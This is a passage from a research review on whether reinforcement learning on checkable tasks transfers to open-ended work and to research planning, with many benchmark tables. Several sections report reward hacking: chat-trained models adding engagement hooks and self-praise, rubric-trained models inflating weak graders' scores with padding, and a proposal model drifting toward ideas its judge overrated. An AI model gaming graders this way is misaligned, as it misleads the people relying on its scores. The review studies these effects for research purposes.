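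Another possibility is that researchers mostly build tests with checkable answers, so progress elsewhere goes unrecorded. If so, new measures of open-ended skills should show large gains. Measures of forecasting and persuasion do, but HealthBench Professional and OpenAI's design tasks show small gains, at least for one new model. METR suspects that benchmark creators also choose fields where they expect progress soon, which would make AI as a whole appear to advance faster than it does.

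The choice of tests also inflates scores in checkable fields. METR (2026) points out that anything a program can grade can become a training task. A benchmark will overstate real ability unless it is more realistic than the tasks companies train on, which is difficult to achieve. Part of the apparent gap between fields may therefore be a gap between performance on practised test formats and performance on ordinary work. Existing scores can't show how large that part is.

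Finally, companies may invest most where customers pay. If so, gains should be large in any profitable field, whether or not its answers can be checked, and small in fields with few customers. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement at professional work partly to "targeted training for professional environments", and the AutomationBench score more than doubled. But few customers pay for solutions to competition-style mathematics problems or unfamiliar puzzle games, where the gains were among the largest. Companies might pursue those for prestige, or because they expect the skills to carry over to paid work, so customer demand is an imperfect guide to what they spend.

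Investment is the hardest explanation to separate from RLVR because the two go together. Software is both profitable and easy to check, and a company that builds thousands of training tasks with verifiers is both investing in a field and applying RLVR to it. OpenAI doesn't say how much it spent on each field or which rewards it used there, so its scores aren't enough to separate their effects.

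## Whether training on checkable tasks improves open-ended ones

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of RLVR by training open models on checkable tasks alone and testing them on other kinds of work. In most of these experiments, the gains carry over to many other checkable tasks and partly to conversation. Training directly on conversation improves it much more, though. Some of the apparent transfer also comes from a base model learning to answer questions at all.

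### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B-Base is an open base model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with 16 rollouts per problem and a reward for correct answers. The other two learned by imitating a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only its solutions that ended in the right answer. For one of these copies, the larger model reasoned at length before answering (its "thinking" mode), and for the other it did not.

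The table shows the results on ten of the study's twelve tests, as percentages.

| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, thinking | Imitation, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
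| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval (spotting fabrications) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Reinforcement learning improved scores on all twelve tests, though only barely on instruction following. Both of the copies trained by imitation got better at mathematics, science and planning but much worse at following instructions.

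A likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards text the model already produces, while imitation pushes it towards another model's text. On the instruction-following prompts, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning, even with no penalty for moving away, and 0.283 after imitation without thinking. When asked for a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote one, while a model trained by imitation repeatedly went over the instructions for about 3,000 tokens.

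Some of the scores are too low to measure ability. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, but one imitation copy scored 2.3%. It must usually have failed to give an answer the scoring software recognised. The planning test is multiple choice with four options, and the base model's 10.7% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the rise to 65.4% therefore comes from learning to answer in the expected form.

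The experiment is good evidence that RLVR on mathematics can help with other checkable tasks, but none of its twelve tests is open-ended, as writing an essay or giving advice would be. Even IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas.

### The Transferability Index

To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. They first calculate the relative gain for a group of tests:

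ΔR = average of (new score − old score) / old score

The index for a group is then

TI = 100 × ΔR for the group / ΔR for mathematics

An index of 50 means that the relative gain in the group's scores was half that in mathematics scores. Any index above zero counts as transfer.

On the four tests of other reasoning (science, programming, planning and healthcare), the copy that imitated answers without thinking has an index of +741.5, far above the others, even though two of its four scores fell. Its relative gains were +14% in science, −21% in programming, +548% in planning and −7% in healthcare, an average of +134%. Its average gain in mathematics was only 18%, and 134 divided by 18 is about 7.4. The planning score started so low that its rise outweighed the other three changes in the average, and the small gain in mathematics inflated the index further.

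Recalculating the index from the individual scores, with and without the planning test, gives a very different picture:

| Training | Index in the paper | Recalculated | Without the planning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 79.6 | 84 | 15 |
| Imitation, thinking | 68.6 | 86 | about 0 |
| Imitation, no thinking | 741.5 | 742 | −25 |

Without the planning test, only reinforcement learning shows clear transfer, and the transfer is much smaller. One test also accounts for most of reinforcement learning's index in the other group, which covers conversation, common sense, instructions and fabrications. That index is 29.3, but it drops to about 5 without the questions about a passage. The paper also reports that the reinforcement learning model averages 60.0 on the four tests of other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0. The individual scores are a better guide than the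 index or the reported average.

Huan and colleagues also applied the index to more than 20 existing open models and concluded that those trained by reinforcement learning transferred better. However, seven of the nine imitation models in their main comparison started from versions already trained to follow instructions, while all five reinforcement learning models started from base models. A model that already follows instructions well can lose more of that ability. One imitation model, s1.1-7B, fell from 80.0% to 40.2% on IFEval, whereas a reinforcement learning model of the same size rose from 47.4% to 48.4%.

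Reinforcement learning did not always preserve this skill either. DAPO-Qwen-32B, the largest model in the comparison trained this way, fell from 83.8% to 59.8%. The experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base is stronger evidence than the survey because all three copies had the same starting point.

### Other subjects with answer keys

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found broadly similar transfer to other reasoning tests. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 54.8% to 63.9% on logic questions and from 79.8% to 91.4% on short programming problems, but stayed at 53.0% on GPQA Diamond. The 7-billion-parameter version instead gained 11.6 points on GPQA Diamond and less than one point on logic and programming. Another model, trained to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning, lost 13.4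 points on programming.

Imitation also transferred well in this study when the solutions were long. A model called LIMO, trained on just 817 worked mathematics solutions, beat its starting model on all six tests outside mathematics. Its score on logic puzzles rose from 26.4% to 44.5%. Length seems to be essential. Training on another set of long solutions raised the score on logic questions from 65.4% to 73.9%, but after training on versions that a language model had shortened, the score was only 59.6%. Models may be carrying over the habit of working through a problem at length and checking each step. Zhou and colleagues did not test conversation or instruction following, so their results don't contradict the harm that Huan and colleagues found.

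The results are less encouraging for models that can already answer questions well. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 published models with their versions before reinforcement learning, most of which could already follow instructions. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.2 points in other fields. The training's effect varied widely, and eight of the 18 models got worse even in the fields they had trained on.

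They then ran their own experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They trained three copies further on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on a mixture of other subjects. Training on mathematics also improved programming, but lowered scores on a group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Training on the mixture improved mathematics but also lowered scores on those tests.

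Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning in fields like law includes the skills needed for mathematics, but not the reverse. That would explain why the mixture helped with mathematics, but not why it didn't help with law and medicine. They add that questions in those fields have little in common with one another. Their finding depends partly on the starting model. When they repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, average scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points instead of falling by 1.8.

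### Separating the prompts from the reward

Comparisons between RLVR and RLHF usually change both the training prompts and the rewards. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many subjects, or chat requests, such as one for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. Either a verifier or a reward model scored the responses.

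The main open-ended test was AlpacaEval 2. A model answers 805 requests, and a second language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the percentage of comparisons the first model wins, adjusted for answer length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
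| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

RLVR on mathematics raised the chat score by 25.6 points, or 45% of the 56.9 points gained from training on chat. Chat training produced 93% of RLVR's gain on MATH500. Transfer was therefore positive both ways but much stronger from chat to mathematics, although chat training produced only 61% of RLVR's gain on the harder AIME problems.

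Chat training helped with mathematics a surprising amount, given that only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may recognise correct and well-reasoned answers to some extent. The base model may also already have had most of the necessary ability, which many kinds of practice would have brought out. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 76.4%.

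The experiment is also a small test of a suggestion Bowkis and colleagues discuss, that practice on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will produce general ability. Replacing mathematics with questions from many subjects raised the chat score by only 5.2 points when a verifier gave the reward. An existing model, General-Reasoner-4B, had trained on 46 times as many questions of this kind and scored only 30.3. More varied questions, and more of them, weren't enough to produce general ability in a model of this size. But the questions were mostly academic, and a developer following the suggestion would also include long tasks that use tools, which might teach different skills.

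The order of training mattered too. When the researchers trained the model with RLVR on mathematics and then on chat, it reached 83.2% on MATH500 and 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. When they trained on chat first and then used RLVR on mathematics, it reached 80.4% on MATH500, but its chat score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. When they followed chat training with verified questions from many subjects instead, the chat score barely changed, ending at 60.4. Narrow training can weaken a model's existing conversational skill, and a broader set of checkable tasks may prevent most of the loss.

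### Learning to answer at all

Almost any training that makes a base model answer a question and then stop will make it better at conversation. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, 25.6% of the base model's responses on Arena-Hard, another chat test, ran to the 4,096-token limit. After RLVR on mathematics, 3.2% did.

The timing of the gains also points to this explanation. With training on the mathematics problems, the model scored 3.0 on AlpacaEval 2 after one pass, 27.2 after five and only 29.9 after fifteen. With chat training, the score rose from 42.4 after five passes to 61.2 after fifteen. RLVR seems to have taught the model something useful for conversation in the first five passes and very little after that.

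A better test starts with a model that has already been trained to follow instructions. The researchers repeated the experiment with one such model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table compares the gains on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Gain from mathematics with a verifier | Gain from chat with a reward model | First gain as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.6 | 56.9 | 45% |
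| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.4 | 49.4 | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.5 | 14.3 | 17% |

On Arena-Hard, RLVR raised Llama's score by 1.2 points, compared with 19.9 for chat training. The Llama model also learned less mathematics, gaining 3.2 points on MATH500 compared with 8.2 for Qwen3-4B-Base, so it had less to transfer, but its chat gain was small even relative to its gain in mathematics. The Qwen models' gains in conversation probably came mostly from learning to respond properly.

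The gains in mathematics came mostly from fewer reasoning errors rather than better formatting. After RLVR, the share of MATH500 problems that Qwen3-4B-Base got wrong through faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. Before training, the model had given correct answers in the wrong format on only 1.8% of problems.

Whether a study reports transfer can depend simply on what it compares the trained model with. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, concluded that reasoning learned through RLVR does not generalise well to open-ended tasks. Their results include these scores for versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

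| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench (chat, −100 to 100) | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.5 | −65.8 | 39.1 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 35.4 | 4.9 | 53.2 |
| Alibaba's own chat version | 37.1 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Reward model on chat, with reasoning | 54.0 | 22.2 | 54.0 |

The model trained on mathematics scores lower than Alibaba's chat version on both chat tests, which supports the paper's conclusion. But it does far better than the base model, and it beats the chat version at creative writing. Neither comparison shows how much further RLVR would improve a model that already converses well, which is what a company starts with when it adds more RLVR to a commercial model.

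### What chat benchmarks measure

All these open-ended scores come from AI judges. Yin and colleagues rescored three of their models with a second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained model's score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and the mathematics-trained model's fell from 29.9 to 8.9. The chat-trained model scored higher with both judges, but its lead shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. The direction of the result therefore looks reliable, but the size of any gain depends heavily on the judge.

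Chat training may also have an unfair advantage, because a reward model and an AI judge can favor the same features in a response. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for signs of reward hacking in a Llama model trained to reason before answering chat requests. The share of its responses ending with a hook to keep the user talking rose by 23 percentage points, and the share praising their own thoroughness rose by 22. If a judge also rewards these habits, the score will rise even if the advice is no better.

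The chat-trained model still led the one trained on mathematics by 77.0 to 62.8 after Yin and colleagues adjusted Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, so longer answers don't explain the difference. People also seem to agree with the AI judges to some degree. In a blind ranking of responses to 50 prompts, the model that reasoned before answering beat an otherwise similar model 62% of the time, consistent with the automatic scores, though with so few prompts this could be due to chance.

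A more basic limitation is that a good reply to a chat request is fairly easy to recognise, unlike good work on the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise. A model can get much better at giving travel advice without getting better at noticing that ten safety studies share an unproven assumption. These benchmarks also test short replies, while a researcher may spend months revising an idea as evidence comes in.

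None of these experiments measured research, so they don't show whether RLVR makes a model better at choosing a question, interpreting a surprising result or judging how far a finding applies. A more direct test would be to give models from before and after RLVR the same unpublished results to interpret, then have experts compare the interpretations without knowing which model wrote them. The starting model would already need to be good at conversation, so that the experts wouldn't mistake learning to answer for better judgement.

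### Larger models and longer tasks

The controlled experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Yin and colleagues limited training responses to 3,072 tokens. Leading models now work for hours with software tools, so they practise skills that a short mathematics problem hardly involves, such as keeping track of a plan. There is still little evidence about whether this kind of practice transfers to other tasks. According to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), most open studies train on one field, typically code or mathematics, and report gains in that field.

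*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training coding agents by reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 code tasks. Performance also improved on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. But Xiaomi trained the model in varied environments, so the result doesn't show what training on code alone would do.

The choice of environment and training method seems to affect how well skills transfer to other tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents transferred better when their training environments contained more information at each step and required more complex planning. Reasoning step by step during training also helped preserve performance in unfamiliar environments, even when it did not improve performance in familiar ones. Training on examples before reinforcement learning helped prevent the model from forgetting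 earlier skills, but weakened transfer to fields the examples did not cover.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports the most detailed results. The researchers further trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot, using only reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects take several hours and are longer than any in the training, the model completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1, though the sample is small. Because the model had already been trained extensively, learning to answer can't explain its gains as it might for a base model.

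The researchers also read pairs of attempts at tasks that only the trained model solved. The original model had lost track of requirements, tested its work too narrowly, broken features that used to work, or checked its results against weak evidence. The training tasks rewarded the opposite habits, which would also be useful in a laboratory, so this is some of the better evidence that RLVR could help with research. But the comparison included only tasks where the training had helped, and all six benchmarks count each attempt as a success or a failure. No one has yet tested whether the same habits help when success can't be defined in advance.

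## Training research skills with rubrics and learned judges

Planning a study and picking a promising idea have no answer key, so researchers have looked for a substitute for the verifier. Some take the criteria for a good plan from published papers, and others train a second model to predict which ideas people will value.

### Grading plans against hidden criteria

A published paper describes a problem and a solution. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta, 2025) turned thousands of papers into planning exercises. One language model read each paper and extracted up to three research goals, each with a reference solution and 15 criteria for a good plan. A second model cut each list to ten criteria and kept the best goal from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning, and similar sets from medical papers and from preprints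 in eight subjects.

One goal was to design a system that rewrites the instructions for software tools so that language models can use the tools better. Some of its criteria repeated requirements from the goal, such as running without human help. Others covered things the goal didn't mention, such as trying out the tools in varied ways and deciding when to stop revising.

The model in training, Qwen3-30B, received only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan, using the criteria and the reference solution. For each criterion, the grader also listed any general faults in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness, an overlooked flaw or needless cost. It counted a criterion as satisfied only if this list was empty.

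The hidden criteria make grading a plan easier than writing one. It takes some insight to realise that the system should try the tools in varied ways, but very little to check whether a plan includes this.

The reward was the share of criteria satisfied, minus 1 if the plan broke the format rules. A plan that satisfied seven of the ten criteria earned 0.7, or −0.3 if it was longer than 750 words. Goel and colleagues added the length limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments. A longer plan is more likely to touch on every criterion, and language models tend to favour long answers when they grade. The limit applied only to the finished plan, so the model could reason at any length before writing it. GRPO then compared eight plans for each goal.

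Training a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the reference solutions lowered the share of criteria it satisfied from 12.0% to 3.4%, while training with the rubric reward raised it to 29.7%. The imitation-trained model picked up the style of the reference solutions but began to miss requirements stated in the goal.

### What experts thought of the plans

To evaluate the main model, 25 machine learning experts compared its plans from before and after training on 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes per judgement, for a total of 225 hours.

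| Question | Share of judgements favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts found the new plans more thorough but harder to carry out, probably because the grader was bad at judging whether an extra step was worth the effort. During training, the grader's scores for cost and effort kept rising, while those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell.

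Some of what the model learned carried over to other fields. A copy trained only on medical goals improved its score on machine learning goals by 15%. However, language models graded this test, and they agreed only modestly with the human experts (0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The medical copy may have partly learned how to write plans that graders score highly.

### Criteria that the question gives away

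If a planner can guess a criterion from the goal, it can satisfy the criterion by restating the goal. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for such criteria in several datasets. The model could infer 31.3% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine learning set from the question alone, and 34.1% of those in their preprint set.

In PaperGym's own dataset, the figure is 3.7%. Each question comes from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer comes from its method and experiments, so most criteria concern decisions that the question doesn't reveal. In the first stage of training, the model learns to match the word choices of a copy of itself that is given the criteria. In the second, it learns from the rubric reward. Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.7 to 38.6 with both stages, compared with about 35.9 with either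 stage alone.

Removing these criteria has drawbacks, though. It makes sense to check for stated requirements, because a plan that ignores one is a bad plan. A criterion that nobody could guess from the question is also more likely to describe what the paper's authors happened to do, so a plan could lose points for taking an original approach. A language model did all the grading, so the benchmark scores don't show whether researchers would find the plans more useful.

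### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) based the reward on citations from the research community. They made 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. A model called Scientific Judge read the title and abstract of each paper, reasoned about them and picked one paper. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, so this step is ordinary RLVR.

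In testing, the judge saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-30B before and after training.

| What the model had to predict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers published up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers published in 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
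| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the first test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. A copy of the judge trained only on computer science papers also improved on physics papers, from 64.4% to 70.9%.

Citations measure popularity as well as merit, since a paper can collect them by being in a crowded field or having well-known authors. Tong and colleagues tested for this with pairs of papers linked to the same researcher and pairs on similar topics, and training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. But the judge also got better at predicting online attention, which suggests that it learned something about what gets noticed. The papers from 2025 had little time to collect citations, so the result for them mostly concerns early popularity, and a paper whose importance becomes clear only after ten years would look poor by that measure.

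This is a particular problem for conceptual research. If nearly everyone in a field shares a false assumption, they will probably cite papers that share it. A judge trained on the physics citations of the 1870s might well have preferred papers about the aether.

### Rewarding ideas that win comparisons

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up idea. For each paper, the model writes several ideas and the judge compares every pair. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four ideas, each takes part in three comparisons. If they win 3, 2, 1 and 0, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The mean is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

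Some ideas in a group nearly always beat others, so GRPO usually has differences in reward to learn from. But these rewards depend only on how the ideas compare with one another, so a group of four brilliant ideas would get the same rewards (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) as a group of four useless ones.

The evaluation relied mainly on language models, and nobody carried out the ideas. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which of two ideas had more potential impact. The trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas beat those of its untrained version on 81.5% of 200 papers from the same months as the training papers, and on 83.0% of 200 later papers. Training also raised the model's average win rate against the three voting models' own ideas from 30.3% to 54.2% on the first set of papers.

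Most of this gain did not depend on citations. When an untrained model did the judging during training, the idea generator still beat its starting version 73.0% of the time on the first set and 70.5% on the second. The ideas may have been better, or the generator may just have learned to produce ideas that language models favor.

In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) compared Scientific Judge with human annotators on a small scale. They trained models to write long-term research proposals, using a language model's grades for novelty, feasibility and relevance as the reward, and used Scientific Judge only for evaluation. On a sample of proposals, its judgments of impact matched human judgments 76.7% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 80.0% of the time. The judge therefore has some value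 outside its original task, though two annotators can't represent a research community.

### Learning one researcher's taste

Researchers also differ in which ideas they like. Gu, Lin and colleagues (*TIGER*, 2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate the same 2,000 ideas. They trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then used that reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write ideas to that rater's taste.

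A reward model can score an idea highly just because it is written confidently, so TIGER has another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it. The rewrite removes promotional wording and unsupported certainty but is meant to keep the scientific content.

A separate quality judge marks each idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Each mark below 4 costs a quarter of a point. For example, an idea with a taste score of 4.5 and marks of 3, 3, 2, 4 and 4 would receive

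4.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 3.5

Excessive length and a wrong format cost up to 2 points each.

The quality judge seems to matter more than the rewriting. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language models, preferred the full method to a version without the quality judge in 69 of 76 comparisons, but to a version without rewriting in only 45 of 76, a margin that could be due to chance. Gu and colleagues add that someone still needs to check how well the rewriting preserves an idea's content.

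The evidence that people prefer TIGER's ideas is thin. Two PhD researchers compared them blind with ideas from GPT-4.1, an old model. One preferred TIGER's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. If neither had a real preference, a split at least as uneven as the combined 36 to 24 would occur about 16% of the time.

The reward models themselves produced a more interesting result. Gu and colleagues tested how often each one could tell which of two ideas a PhD researcher had rated higher:

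| Ratings used to train the reward model | Accuracy for PhD 1 | Accuracy for PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher's | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other PhD researcher's | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| A language model's (range of three) | 54.4–67.1% | 45.8–62.0% |

The two people's tastes were more like each other's than like any language model's. Two people are a very small sample, and the reward models trained on language models' ratings also received a literature review that the others did not. But *Ideation Arena* (2026), which is based on more than 6,000 comparisons by researchers, also reports that language models often disagree with experts about research ideas, especially about feasibility. Winning votes from language models, as Scientific Thinker did, is therefore weak evidence that researchers would want to pursue an idea.

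### Over-optimising for the grader

Reward hacking happens with rubric graders too. Goel and colleagues saw it after about 120 training steps, when the frozen copy's grades kept rising but grades from Claude Sonnet 4 stopped keeping pace. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. The researchers used the version from step 100 for their main results.

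Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem on medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and calculated how many of those judgments a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

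With the weak grader, the share of new medical criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false by the panel's standards. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made similar mistakes, giving credit when an answer met only one half of a two-part criterion or discussed the right topic without making the required point.

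The same study also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model closely related to the grader that Goel and colleagues used. Judged against the panel, it wrongly gave credit on 37% of medical criteria and 31% of science criteria. Goel and colleagues told their grader to list a plan's weaknesses first to make it stricter, so their grader's error rate may have been lower.

Using a stronger grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. After training with the strong grader, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so a false or irrelevant addition lowered the score only slightly. The plans that experts found thorough but less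 feasible may reflect a milder form of the same problem.

### When someone carries out the ideas

Even experts can be wrong about which ideas will work. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) recounts an earlier study in which experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI's advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. Goel et al., Wang et al., Tong et al. and Gu et al. all judged plans or ideas without carrying them out. In medicine, carrying out a half-trained model's plans could harm patients.

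AI research is easier to test. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used experimental results directly as the reward. Qwen3-30B proposed ways to improve the training of a small language model, and an automated system wrote the code and ran the experiments. The average result improved over 68 rounds, but the best result in each round did not. Complex ideas often failed because the system couldn't implement them, so the model learned to propose simple ones. Two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 in the last.

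In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) got better results by combining a learned judge with real experiments. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the design and training of other language models. They estimated that testing every proposal would have cost more than $16 million, so they had GPT-6 Sol use 100 real results to predict how much each proposal would help. Three times during training, they tested some of the proposals with the highest predictions and gave GPT-6 Sol the true outcomes. The whole process took 200 real runs.

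They then tested the proposals by experiment on tasks held out of training. The table shows gains for the standard kind of language model, measured as how much better the target model predicts text, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Source of the proposals | Average gain | Proposals that made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, shown 300 past results | 4.0 | 40.8% |
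| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 past results | 6.2 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 17.1 | 39.2% |

In a separate run, Lin and colleagues left one family of language models out of the training. The trained model's proposals for that family gained 53.7 on average, compared with 20.2 for GPT-6 Sol's. The best of every four proposals also improved, whereas the best ideas in the study by Si and colleagues did not. This may be because Lin and colleagues gave a bonus for less common kinds of proposal and penalised repeats.

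Running real experiments during training improved the results, but a version that relied on a fixed set of 200 real results still gained 14.8 on average. The experiments had a larger effect on the reliability of GPT-6 Sol's predictions. In a version that kept only the first 100 results, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at predicting which of two proposals would do better fell from 72% to 37% by step 128, which is worse than chance. In the main version, it was 61% at that step. GPT-6 Sol had not changed, but the model in training had moved towards proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. One was a change to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. GPT-6 Sol predicted that the change would help one family of models, but it did harm. Without correction, the change grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals for that family by step 64. In the main version, its share fell to 8% after GPT-6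 Sol received the true outcome.

### Has this training reached conceptual research?

These studies refute the strongest version of the claim, that reinforcement learning can improve only skills with an answer key. Experts preferred the plans of a model that had learned from rubrics. Lin and colleagues improved a model's judgement about which experiments to run by having it learn mostly from predictions, and the experiments it proposed got better real results.

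But their study had a clear metric, so it is what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research. The other methods measure something easier to check than whether an idea is good. A rubric measures how well a plan covers points taken from a finished paper, Scientific Judge predicts citations, and TIGER predicts one person's ratings. These measures are useful when they track quality, and in empirical research later experiments can show where they don't, as they did for GPT-6 Sol. Conceptual research lacks this check, and none of these studies trained a model mainly on philosophy or on arguments about what a safety test shows.

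The rubric method could also work in philosophy. Criteria taken from a philosopher's paper might favour that philosopher's position, but a rubric could also include criteria that most philosophers accept, such as defining key terms and answering the strongest objection. A model could probably learn to do both more reliably. Judging whether its answer to the objection succeeds is harder, and experts who disagree about the position may disagree about that too.

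The ten safety papers that all rest on one unproven theory are a more hopeful case. A rubric could reward reviews of the evidence that look for assumptions the studies share, and a model trained on it might learn to look for them. That would improve conceptual work, but it depends on someone already knowing about this kind of mistake. Researchers could test whether the skill extends further by leaving one known kind of mistake out of every rubric and checking whether the trained model still catches it.

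## How AI agents do at research that has a score

Progress on some research problems can be measured with a number, so they need neither a rubric nor a learned judge. An AI agent (a model that can run code and use other software) can try an idea, read its score and try again. In two studies from Anthropic, agents working this way outscored human researchers on alignment problems. But agents did badly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method, and when researchers from Princeton and elsewhere gave them research questions with no score.

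### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem. A weak model labels training examples for a stronger one, with some mistakes, and researchers look for ways to train the strong model to outperform the weak one.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described giving this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and its teacher had 0.5 billion. Given two chat responses, the models had to pick the one that people preferred. The agents tried to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR):

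PGR = (strong model's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

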